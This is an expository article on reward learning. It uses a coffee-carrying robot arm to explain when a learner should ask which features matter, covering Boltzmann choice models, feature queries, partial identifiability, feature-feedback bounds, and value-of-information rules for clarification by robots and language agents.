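# When an AI should ask which features matter before learning a reward

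## Rewards, features and the kinds of question a learner can ask

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do or how they answer questions. The system learns a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches the person's wishes. A robot can then use that rule to look for high-scoring behaviour in situations that nobody has shown it. Researchers developed this approach because writing the right rule by hand is often hard. Most of the evidence is indirect. The person performs the task or picks the better of two attempts, and the system infers the reward function from that. But the system can also ask directly which aspects of the task matter. Whether that question is worth the person's effort depends on what the system can't work out from the other evidence.

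Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person. They describe each path of the arm by four features, a feature being a measurable aspect of behaviour that may affect how good it is. The four are how upright the cup stays, how high the robot's hand is above the table, and how far the hand is, horizontally, from the laptop and from the person. The arm should keep the cup upright, stay low, and keep away from both laptop and person. The reward takes the field's traditional form, a weighted sum:

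reward = w₁ × uprightness + w₂ × height + w₃ × distance to laptop + w₄ × distance to person

Each weight w sets how much its feature counts and in which direction. Height gets a negative weight because the arm should stay low. The numbers below compare path A, which passes close to the laptop, with path B, which goes around it towards the person. They are illustrative averages along each path, with distances in metres.

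| Feature | Path A | Path B | Laptop-first weights | Person-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright (1 = fully) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Height above table | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Distance to laptop | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Distance to person | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With the laptop-first weights, path A scores 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and path B scores 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.8, so the arm should take B. With the person-first weights, A scores 1.72 and B scores 1.44, so the arm should take A. The robot has measured both paths exactly, but it cannot choose between them until it has some idea of the weights.

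### Inferring weights from choices

People do not always choose the best path, so the learner needs a model of how their choices relate to their reward. The standard one is the Boltzmann model, which treats people as "noisily rational", meaning they are more likely to choose better options but can still choose worse ones.

P(path) = exp(β × reward of that path) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the paths on offer

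The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably a person's behaviour or answers follow their true reward. Suppose the person holds the laptop-first weights, under which B beats A by 0.4. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so B wins half the time. The person picks B about 60% of the time at β = 1, about 88% at β = 5, and almost always at β = 20. A low β can also mean that the person is perfectly careful but the robot lacks a feature they care about. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use this second reading in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*.

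A comparison shows the person two behaviours and asks which they prefer, and the robot uses this model to infer the weights from the answer. Suppose the robot initially considers the two sets of weights equally likely, and the person picks path B. With β = 5, that answer has a probability of 88% under the laptop-first weights and 20% under the person-first weights, so the robot's belief in the laptop-first weights rises from 50% to 82%. With β = 1, the same answer raises it only to 58%, and with β = 0 it stays at 50%. The answer gives no information about how much the cup's tilt matters to the person, because both paths keep the cup equally upright and that term cancels.

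A working system does the same thing over a continuous range of weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) represent the robot's belief as a large sample of possible weightings in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up on the same coffee task. They update this belief by multiplying in the probability of each new answer, and choose the next pair of paths to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

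A demonstration, in which the person performs the task, fits the same formula. The person is choosing from a much larger set of options, which includes every path along which they could have steered the arm. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes this idea. It treats demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing the robot away or switching it off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, in line with a reward.

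The learner can't sum over every possible path, so in practice it samples them. In the usual procedure, as Bobu and colleagues describe it, the robot generates paths that score well under its current weights and compares their average feature values with those of the demonstrations. If the person kept the cup 0.6 metres from the laptop on average and the robot's paths average 0.3, the robot raises the weight on laptop distance. It then generates new paths and repeats the comparison until the averages agree. Matching averages can still leave the person's preferences unclear. Bobu and colleagues point out that someone who steers a cup around a laptop may be protecting the laptop, or may just like curved paths.

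Using one β for the whole person is crude, since someone can watch the cup closely and forget about the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β, which multiplies that feature's term in the sum. A high β means the demonstrations closely follow the person's wishes on that feature. If β is zero, the feature drops out of the formula and the demonstrations carry no information about its weight.

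### Label, demonstration and feature queries

So far the robot has only watched or offered pairs of paths. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) sets out three types of question that a robot learning from demonstrations can ask.

In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In one example, a robot holding a cereal box asked, "Can I pour cereal like this?" A yes gives the robot one more good example. A no is harder to use, because it applies to the whole motion even though the fault may lie in one short part.

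In a demonstration query, the robot chooses a starting situation and asks the person to show what to do from there. For example, it might move its hand to an unusual position and ask how to add salt from that point.

A feature query is about a feature itself, such as whether it matters or what values it may take. Holding a bottle, the robot asked whether it should keep this orientation at the start and whether it could pour from different heights. Cakmak and Thomaz's list does not include comparisons. They are most like label queries, since in both the robot supplies the behaviour and the person judges it.

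Cakmak and Thomaz identified four kinds of feature query from the questions people asked while learning tasks from videos. The third column gives a question one of those people asked, and the last column applies the same kind of query to the coffee arm.

| Kind | Form | Example from Cakmak and Thomaz | For the coffee arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance test | Does it matter? | "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" | Does distance to the laptop matter? |
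| Invariance test | Must it have this value? | "Small circles are always one red and some blues?" | Must the cup stay exactly upright? |
| Value test | May it have this value? | "Can I do the motion without tilting this?" | May the hand pass 20 cm from the laptop? |
| Value request | What values may it have? | "How far do I lower it?" | How close to the laptop may the hand come? |

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a no to the relevance test sets a feature's weight to zero. A yes rules out zero but leaves the weight's size and sign open, so the robot still needs demonstrations or comparisons to learn it. Answers about permitted values are harder to express as weights. "Never within 20 cm" is a limit, whereas a positive weight on distance rewards every extra centimetre, even beyond that limit. To use such an answer, the robot has to add a different kind of feature, such as the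 share of the path that lies inside the 20 cm zone.

### Where feature queries came from

Cakmak and Thomaz borrowed the feature query from text classification, where a program learns to sort documents into categories. People usually help train such a program by giving the category of each document they are shown. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) also asked whether particular words helped to distinguish a category. One of their tasks was to pick out news stories about Hurricane Mitch. A classifier with few examples may rely on words like "storm" and "damage", which also appear in stories about Hurricane George, but a person can see at once that the hurricanes' names distinguish the stories.

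Eight people, six of them graduate students, judged words and documents for five such tasks. They took 2.82 seconds on average to judge a word and 14.31 to judge a document, about five times as long. They picked out 65% of the twenty most informative words, as computed from the full labelled collection, while a classifier that had seen 50 labelled documents found 38%. People could therefore quickly supply knowledge that the program could extract from examples only slowly. They did make mistakes, as when one participant passed over "ct" in a task about company earnings, not realising that it stood for cents.

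Raghavan and colleagues then replayed the stored answers in a simulation. When a person had marked a word as relevant, the program multiplied its value by ten so that the classifier would rely on it more. After seven labelled documents, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.04 to 0.60 for Hurricane Mitch and from 0.61 to 0.73 for earnings.

That comparison counts documents but not the time people spend judging words. The program could show up to ten words a round, and at the measured speeds, judging ten words in each of five rounds takes about as long as labelling ten more documents. The Mitch result still clearly holds after allowing for this time, since the score without word feedback was only 0.08 after 22 documents, but the earnings result does not, because the ordinary method had reached 0.80 by then. Asking about features helped most when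 a few words were enough to classify a document and the program was slow to find those words from labelled examples alone.

In 2009 Druck, Settles and McCallum's *Active Learning by Labeling Features* compared the two kinds of question over the same amount of labeling time. Their program marked fields in apartment advertisements, such as rent, utilities and contact details, and asked people which field a word indicates ("call", for example, indicates contact). People needed about four seconds to label a word and two to skip one that had no clear answer. In ten simulated minutes, questions about words brought the program to 74.6% accuracy, against 57.9% for the best method that had people label the text itself. Three real annotators also got better results with words. Some of the gap may come from differences in the training methods, since even words picked at random gave 64.8%.

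Words are easy to ask about because everyone who reads English knows what "call" means, and Cakmak and Thomaz thought this was crucial to the method's success. A robot's features, however, may be joint angles or coordinates with no everyday name. Their solution was to have the robot use its body to ask. It could hold the bottle at an angle and ask about "this orientation", so the person wouldn't need to know what rotation around an axis meant.

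### Language agents with incomplete requests

A language agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, starts from a request in words instead of a demonstration, and the request is often just as incomplete. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to produce a quarterly report and spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The paper describes a task with four parameters (goal, input, constraints and context) and studies what happens when the agent is missing one of them.

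Unstated requirements take the place of unknown weights in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). The user has a hidden intent that determines the reward for the finished job, and the agent updates its belief about that intent with every message. A clarification question is about a requirement that the request omits or leaves ambiguous. It serves the same purpose as a feature query and comes in the same four kinds. If a request mentions quarters, for example, the agent could ask "Does it matter which sort of quarter I use?", "Must they be fiscal quarters?", "May I use calendar quarters?" or "Which quarters does your company use?"

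*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system for predicting which news articles a reader would prefer. GPT-4 listed ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and the system used the same weighted sum and the same kind of choice model as for the coffee arm. A statistical program picked the most informative comparison, and GPT-4 put it into plain English. The reader's answers set the weights, but the list of features was GPT-4's guess.

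Even a list of ten is too simple for open-ended requests, because nobody can write down in advance everything a user might mean by "a quarterly report". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore have a language model propose a handful of possible intents and score each against the conversation so far. This roughly approximates the exact update in the two-path example.

The larger difference is timing. The coffee arm learns first and carries coffee afterwards, so a question during teaching interrupts no work. A language agent receives its task in the first message and may act before it asks. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts responses to vague requests into Ask, Assume and Unaware. It includes Assume because, in a sample of responses, some agents acknowledged the ambiguity, stated an assumption and carried on. A user who reads a stated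 assumption can at least object to it.

The harm from acting before asking depends on whether the user can still correct the result. In the model of Gulati and colleagues, actions already taken on a wrong assumption cannot be undone, so a late answer can improve only the remaining work. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for the case in which the user sees the result and corrects it. In that case, an agent that delivers a draft using calendar quarters is in effect making a label query, and the user's correction tells it which quarters to use without a separate question.

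## What demonstrations cannot show about which features matter

Suppose someone gives the coffee arm ten demonstrations in which the cup always stays upright but the hand passes the laptop at distances from 5 to 70 centimetres. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care a lot but have been too busy watching the cup. Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own β to represent this difference, and their model also shows why demonstrations can't reveal which explanation is right.

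### Indifference and inattention look the same

In that model, the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to

exp(β₁w₁ × uprightness + β₂w₂ × height + β₃w₃ × distance to laptop + β₄w₄ × distance to person)

Each β appears only multiplied by its weight. The laptop term is therefore zero both when the person doesn't care about the laptop (w₃ = 0) and when they care but didn't attend to it (β₃ = 0), so every path is equally probable under both explanations.

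Say the robot starts with 50:50 odds between the two explanations. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. For a demonstration that ratio is 1, so after a thousand demonstrations the odds are still 50:50. Suppose the robot then asks, "Does distance to the laptop matter?", and people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. A yes has a probability of 0.9 if the person cares and 0.1 if they don't, so the ratio is 9 and one yes moves the odds to 90:10.

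The answer helps because it depends on the feature's weight, not on what the person was watching during the demonstrations. This is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. If someone says yes to 90% of the features that matter and 60% of those that don't, a yes moves even odds that a feature matters only to 60:40.

The arm's best path can depend on which explanation is right. With the laptop-first weights from the earlier table, the arm should take path B. If the laptop's weight is zero and the others are unchanged, path A scores higher, with 1.3 to path B's 1.1.

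A standard learner uses one β for the whole person, which assumes that the person was equally reliable on every feature. It therefore moves away from 50:50, treating the scattered laptop distances as evidence that the weight is close to zero. More demonstrations of the same kind strengthen this inference, even if the person was just distracted.

Even when β is above zero, a person may pay so little attention to a feature that its weight is learnable in principle but hardly in practice. Suppose the laptop's weight is 1.0 and the person repeatedly chooses between two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop, 0.1 and 0.7 metres. At β = 5, they take the farther path 95% of the time, and four or five choices are enough on average to reach 90:10 odds against their being indifferent to that distance. At β = 0.1, they take it 51.5% of the time, and reaching the same odds takes about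 4,900 choices.

Knowing that a feature matters does not establish how large its weight is, and the demonstrations may not either, because they reflect the product of the weight and β. Suppose that product is 0.2 for the laptop and 1.0 for the person, and β is 1 for the other two features. Equal attention to every feature would imply the person-first weights, under which the arm should take path A. But the laptop's weight could also be 1.0 with a β of 0.2, and then path B is better, 2.0 to 1.8. The laptop matters in both cases, so the relevance test can't distinguish them. This is why Merker and colleagues' robot names the feature it is unsure about and then asks for new demonstrations focused on that feature.

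### Four reasons why a weight stays unclear

Inattention is only one of the reasons why demonstrations may leave a weight open, and the best question depends on the reason.

| Cause | In the coffee task | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The person watched the cup and forgot the laptop | A relevance test, then demonstrations with the laptop in mind |
| A situation that never exercised the feature | The laptop stood so far away that all paths kept about the same distance from it | A demonstration query with the laptop in the way |
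| Features that varied together | The laptop stood right in front of the person, so avoiding one meant avoiding both | A comparison between paths that separate the two |
| A missing feature | The person steered around a stack of papers, which the robot does not measure | An open question about what else matters |

Merker and colleagues represent both inattention and poor coverage as a β near zero, since the demonstrations are uninformative in either case. But the difference matters when the robot chooses what to ask. If the laptop was out of the way, the robot can have it moved to the middle of the table and ask for another demonstration, and an attentive person will show how much room to leave. If the person forgot the laptop, they may ignore it again even after it is moved.

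When two features vary together, the robot can learn only their combined effect. If the distances to the laptop and to the person are equal on every path, weights of 1.0 and 0.5 predict the same behaviour as weights of 0.5 and 1.0. If both features matter, asking about each one gets a yes both times, and the robot still can't tell how much weight each should have. Asking the person to compare two paths is better here, provided the robot can find two on which the distances differ from each other. Asking whether a feature matters works well when one of the features varied by accident. In Bobu and colleagues' example of a cup steered around a laptop, the answer "No, I don't care about curves" rules out one explanation.

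### How a robot can notice a missing feature

A missing feature is harder to deal with, because the robot has no weight for it to be uncertain about. It can also make the robot learn the wrong thing about the features it does have. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot measures its height above the table but not its distance from people. The push happens to lower the robot's hand, so the robot learns to stay low.

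Their remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as a request about height. Someone who wanted the hand lower would push straight down. A mostly sideways push wastes effort if height is the aim, so the person was probably after something else. The robot computes the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows, and estimates

β = k ÷ (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push))

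Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of directions in which a push can act, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If the actual push took 10 units of effort, β is 3.5 when the smallest push would have taken 9 units and 0.39 when it would have taken 1. The robot changes its weights less when its estimate of β is lower.

Bobu and colleagues first tried the estimate on recordings of twelve people pushing a robot arm that was carrying a cup, to correct the arm's height, its distance from them or the cup's angle. The researchers then varied which features the robot knew, so the same push could correct a known feature in one analysis and a missing one in another. The estimated β was significantly higher for known features than for missing ones, where it was close to zero.

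In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected the robot while it was learning. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the robot knew the feature, there was no detectable difference. Estimating β helped because the robot ignored pushes it could not explain, but it still did not learn what the person wanted. The researchers also told participants which feature to correct, so the experiment does not show how often the robot would mistake ordinary, aimless nudges for evidence of a missing feature.

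*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to whole demonstrations. The robot considers many sets of weights, each with a range of values for a single β. The method scales every set of weights to the same overall size, because doubling all the weights and halving β would otherwise give identical predictions. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, nothing the robot can represent explains the demonstration, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

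In their example, the robot measures efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When a person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot still favored the right weights, with a moderately high β. When a perfect simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance the robot did not measure, its belief remained spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

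A low β is a good reason to ask an open question, but it does not prove that a feature is missing, because a person who moves the arm at random also produces a low β. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more features a robot has, the more easily some combination of them will fit any one demonstration, so a missing feature can also be mistaken for a little noise. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to show that no single set of weights fits them all. Even when a low β does come from a missing feature, it does not identify that feature, so the person still has to say what it is and perhaps teach the robot to measure it.

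### What stays unknown with unlimited data

Some ambiguity remains even when people overlook nothing and the robot lacks no feature. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, and the reward is "partially identifiable" when the data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards belong to that set when the data are unlimited and the person follows the assumed model exactly.

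Two reward functions are indistinguishable if both would produce the same data. This is harmless if both also lead to the same behaviour in the task at hand. When the demonstrator is noisily rational and their degree of rationality, β, is known, there are provably only two kinds of change to the reward that demonstrations cannot reveal, apart from changes in situations the person can never reach.

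Potential shaping is one way to change the reward without changing the best behaviour. It adds a bonus when the arm enters a state and removes it when the arm leaves, with an adjustment for delay. Over a whole path, these changes cancel except at the start and end.

The other kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose that lifting the cup spills coffee one time in ten. A penalty of 10 for each spill and a penalty of 1 for each lift both average 1 per lift, so they produce the same demonstrations and, as long as the arm stays where it learned, the same behaviour. On a wobbly table where half the lifts end in a spill, however, the average penalty per lift is 5 under the first reward and still 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of the outcomes change, the demonstrations may put no limit on the average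 reward the robot assigns to an action. In the coffee case, lifts and spills are again features that vary together, and the robot can separate them by asking, "Would you mind the lifting if nothing spilled?"

In theory, comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. If people compare short pieces of behaviour and make errors exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. Perfectly consistent choices reveal less because they show only which option is better, while the frequency of errors also shows by how much. This advantage depends on the exact form of the errors, and real people's errors are unlikely to match the model.

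Skalse and colleagues also prove that when two sources of data each reveal something the other doesn't, using both always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They do not analyse feature queries, but feature queries and demonstrations can meet this condition. Demonstrations by someone who forgot the laptop can reveal the relative sizes of the other weights, and a truthful answer about relevance adds whether the laptop's weight is zero, though it reveals nothing about the sizes.

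A robot that learns each β from the same demonstrations as the reward may still need to ask which features matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a relevant result that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. If a learner infers both the reward and the model of the person's behaviour from one stream of data, and prefers the simplest joint explanation, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the person wrong. The information needed to distinguish these from the correct solution has to come from somewhere else, such as the person's answer to a question or a prior assumption about what people want.

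### How much effort feature feedback can save

Asking which features matter may be much quicker than relying on examples, even where examples would eventually reveal them. The clearest proofs of this are about classification, where a person gives the correct category and also points to a feature.

In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) consider a program that sorts documents into k categories. It represents each document as a mixture of T topics, only some of which predict the category. A person labels a document and highlights a word that helps predict the label, such as "filibuster" for politics, and the program counts how often the topics linked to that word go with each label. If P topics are predictive and equally common, the number of documents needed grows in proportion to P × ln(Tk). With 10 predictive topics and two categories, that expression is 76 for 1,000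 topics and 83 for 2,000, so adding 1,000 irrelevant topics raises it by less than a tenth.

Without the highlighted words, even finding an assignment of topics to categories that fits the labels is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The limit is computational, and the labels may well contain the information needed.

The guarantee assumes that people do not systematically highlight misleading words or avoid useful ones. When five annotators highlighted words in newsgroup posts, in four of the five categories the words they chose were better predictors than the words they passed over. The exception was items for sale, because some annotators confused those posts with ones about cars or computer graphics. In simulations, the benefit shrank as the number of labelled documents grew.

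A stronger guarantee holds when the person explains the program's mistakes. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues give the example of a program that labels a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that separates it from a horse, "lives in water". If the animals fall into m groups, and one feature always separates any two groups with different labels, the program makes at most m² mistakes. This is because each mistake adds one condition to a rule, and there can be at most m rules with m conditions each. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which could even be infinite.

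On a set of 101 animals with 21 features, one run needed 14 corrections. A later paper, *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), allows for teachers who make mistakes and proves bounds that also don't depend on the number of features. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies the same protocol in a more general framework.

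Nobody tells a reward learner the correct reward for a path, and a demonstration does not show which mistake it corrects, so the mistake bounds do not apply directly. The idea that effort should depend on the number of features that matter, and not on the number that could matter, might still apply.

In *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback*, Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak (2019) prove a version of this for a reward that is a weighted sum, like the coffee arm's. Their program recommends articles one at a time. The reader rates each article and can highlight words that influenced the rating. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best article. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over T recommendations with d features, of which k matter, grows as follows.

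| What the program learns from | Growth of regret | With d = 1,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | d√T | 1,000√T |
| Ratings, plus the assumption that few features matter | √(dk) × √T | 100√T |
| Ratings and highlighted features | k√T | 10√T |

The proof assumes that each relevant feature has at least probability p of appearing in a random article and being highlighted. Finding them all adds a loss of about 1/p², which is 4 when p is one half and 400 when it is one in twenty. Highlighting five irrelevant words does fairly little harm, since it only raises k, the number of features, from 10 to 15. Missing a relevant feature is more serious, because a program that stops looking too early keeps losing reward on every later recommendation. By this reasoning, a robot that asks which features matter should guard more against leaving out a relevant feature than against including an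 irrelevant one.

This is still quite different from learning by demonstration, because the reader gives every article a numerical rating. The saving also depends on having a long list of features, most of them irrelevant. The coffee arm has four features, all of which matter, so k equals d and the theorem guarantees no saving. The reason for the arm to ask is the β argument, which would hold even with a single feature. A language agent facing an open-ended request has far more possible requirements to consider, so the saving could be larger, but none of these theorems covers that setting.

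### When better demonstrations are enough

Besides feature queries, observing a person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as in work by Kareem Amin and co-authors and by Haoyang Cao and co-authors that Skalse and colleagues cite. For the coffee arm, this could mean moving the laptop between demonstrations so that distance to the laptop no longer matches distance to the person. Varying the environment works well for unexercised features and features that vary together, and it spares the person from answering questions about weights. It does not address inattention, unless the new layout makes the person notice the laptop.

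Some ambiguity is also not worth removing. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the robot learned to choose good paths even from demonstrators who ignored the arm's height, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. Asking about height would have done little to improve the robot's choices.

The most basic limit of a feature query is that the robot can only ask about features on its own list. If the person wants the cup kept away from the stack of papers, the robot can ask about uprightness, height, laptop and person, get four truthful answers, and still carry the coffee over the papers. It would even have some reason to be confident, since it would know whether each feature on its list matters. Only an open question, or a demonstration that none of the four features can explain, could lead the robot to consider the papers.

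## When a question is worth its cost

A feature query can waste the person's time even when it settles something that no number of demonstrations would. If the arm would take the same path whatever the answer, it has no reason to ask. Decision theorists therefore judge a question by its value of information, which is how much they expect the answer to improve the choice that follows.

### From an answer to a better path

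Suppose the arm can take a short path past the laptop or a detour around it. The short path is worth 10 if the laptop doesn't matter to the person and −20 if it does. The detour is worth 6 either way. The robot estimates a 0.3 chance that the laptop matters and, for now, assumes the person would answer correctly.

1. Find the best action now. The short path is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 on average, so the arm would take the detour, worth 6.
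2. Find the best action after each answer. After a no, the arm would take the short path and get 10. After a yes, it would take the detour and get 6.
3. Average over the answers: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8.
4. Subtract the value of acting now: 8.8 − 6 = 2.8. This is the value of information.
5. Subtract the cost of asking. If the interruption costs 1, the net value is 1.8 and the robot should ask. If it costs 3, the robot should take the detour without asking.

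All of the 2.8 comes from the chance that the answer is no, because if the answer is yes, the arm takes the same detour it would have taken without the question.

A question is worth less when the answer is unreliable. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, they say no with probability 0.66, and a no lowers the chance that the laptop matters to 0.045. The short path is worth 8.64 after a no, and the average over both answers is 7.74, so the question is worth 1.74. If answers are correct less than about 74% of the time, the detour is still better even after a no, so the question is worth nothing. For the person in the last section, who says yes to 90% of the features that matter and 60% of those that don't, the question is worth 0.34.

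Higher stakes don't always make a question more valuable. If the penalty for hitting the laptop were 200 instead of 20, a perfect answer would still be worth 2.8, because the arm would take the detour anyway without one. A 90% reliable answer would be worth nothing, because even a 4.5% chance of that penalty would keep the arm off the short path.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend a well-known result to show that the value of asking a question can't be negative if the cost of asking is left out. The agent can always ignore the answer and follow its original plan, and asking doesn't change that plan's average value. The proof assumes that the agent predicts the answers with the right probabilities and still has the same actions available afterwards. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the value can't be positive when the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization,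 or the value of its later actions. Authorization matters because an agent that is sure what the user wants may still need permission to do it.

People seem to make a similar calculation when deciding whether to ask a question. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) studied this using imagined situations. In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When there were many drinks to list, people asked for clarification more often if they didn't know the customer's taste. When there were few, they tended to list them all. In the second, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask or act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Their ratings for asking were about 20 points out of 100 higher when there were two or more options instead of one, but raising the stakes of a mistake added only about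 4.5 points.

### Why the most informative question can be the wrong one

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, usually in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. For the laptop question, information gain and the value of information peak at different points.

| Chance that the laptop matters | Information gain from a perfect answer | Value of a perfect answer |
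|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 1.3 |
| 0.13 | 0.56 bits | 3.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 bits | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 bits | 0.8 |

The robot is most uncertain at 0.5, but the answer is most valuable near 0.13, where the two paths are about equally good. Above that point, the detour is increasingly likely to be right anyway.

The two measures can also rank questions differently. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that height matters, and both paths keep the hand at the same height. Asking about height gains 1 bit, while asking about the laptop, which has a 30% chance of mattering, gains 0.88 bits. A robot that maximizes information gain therefore asks about height, even though the answer can't change its choice of path and asking about the laptop is worth 2.8.

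Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the reward for doing the task is replaced with the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to the user's true intent. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore acts as if its only goal were to have accurate beliefs about that intent.

This can be reasonable for a robot that will use the learned reward in situations nobody has specified yet, since height may matter on the next table. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) makes the related point that the value of information doesn't directly cover conversations that aren't meant to inform a particular decision. When the robot does know its future tasks, it should add up the answer's value across all of them. If the arm will choose between the same two paths a hundred times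 and the person's preference is stable, an answer worth 2.8 per trip is worth 280 in total.

### Rules for deciding when to ask

The simplest rule is to ask a fixed number of questions, whatever the answers are. A confidence threshold is more flexible, because the agent keeps asking until its best guess is, say, 90% likely to be right. For the coffee arm, that means asking whenever the chance that the laptop matters is between 10% and 90%. If a question carries a penalty of 1 and the answer is perfect, asking has positive net value when that chance is between about 4% and 75%. The ranges differ because the threshold weights both errors equally, whereas wrongly taking the short path loses 26 and an unnecessary detour loses only 4.

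Another rule subtracts a question's cost from its information gain. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) applies this rule to comparisons and proves that a robot maximizing information gain should stop asking exactly when even the best question's gain is less than its cost. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), information gain also favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. It is hard to decide how much a bit is worth. In the table above, a bit is worth 2 when the chance is 0.5 and about 6 when it is 0.13, so no single value suits both cases.

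Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, which lets the user set a success rate instead. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. A statistical method called conformal prediction then determines which options are still plausible:

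1. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the right option in each.
2. For each example, the program computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. For a target of 85% success, it finds the score that about 85% of the examples do not exceed. Suppose this is 0.8.
4. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If only one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

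If new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples and the person answers truthfully, the robot picks the right step at least 85% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the robot then has to ask more often. The researchers used a slightly stricter cutoff to allow for chance in the choice of examples. In kitchen scenarios, KnowNo chose the right plan in about 87% of cases with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, asking for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. A simpler rule based on PaLM-2L's raw probabilities had to ask in 81% of cases to reach the same success rate. Without any help, the plan was right only 62% of the time.

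The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in recognizing objects or carrying out movements. It counts every failure equally, so putting the metal bowl in the microwave uses up no more of the permitted 15% than a harmless mistake. The guarantee also doesn't measure whether an interruption was worth it.

| Rule | When the agent asks | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Until it reaches the limit | The number of questions |
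| Confidence threshold | While its best guess is too uncertain | The threshold |
| Information gain | While the gain exceeds the cost | The cost of a question in bits |
| Conformal prediction | When more than one option remains | A success rate and labelled examples |
| Net value of information | While the expected improvement exceeds the cost | The value of each outcome and the cost of asking, on one scale |

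Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared three of these rules, estimating beliefs the same way for each. Their agents answered ambiguous factual questions for simulated users, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it had already seen the correct answer. The value-of-information rule raised its score to as much as 0.553, with an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain rule reached 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and asking as many as 9 did not improve the score. A threshold on uncertainty scored 0.522 with 3.9 questions. An ordinary prompt without any explicit calculation scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, so the calculation improved this model's answers only slightly.

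The value-of-information agent's advantage was clearer when users could correct a wrong answer. It needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total to score 0.57, while the information-gain agent needed 6.9 to score 0.58. The value-of-information agent could calculate that answering and letting the user correct the answer would sometimes take less effort than asking first.

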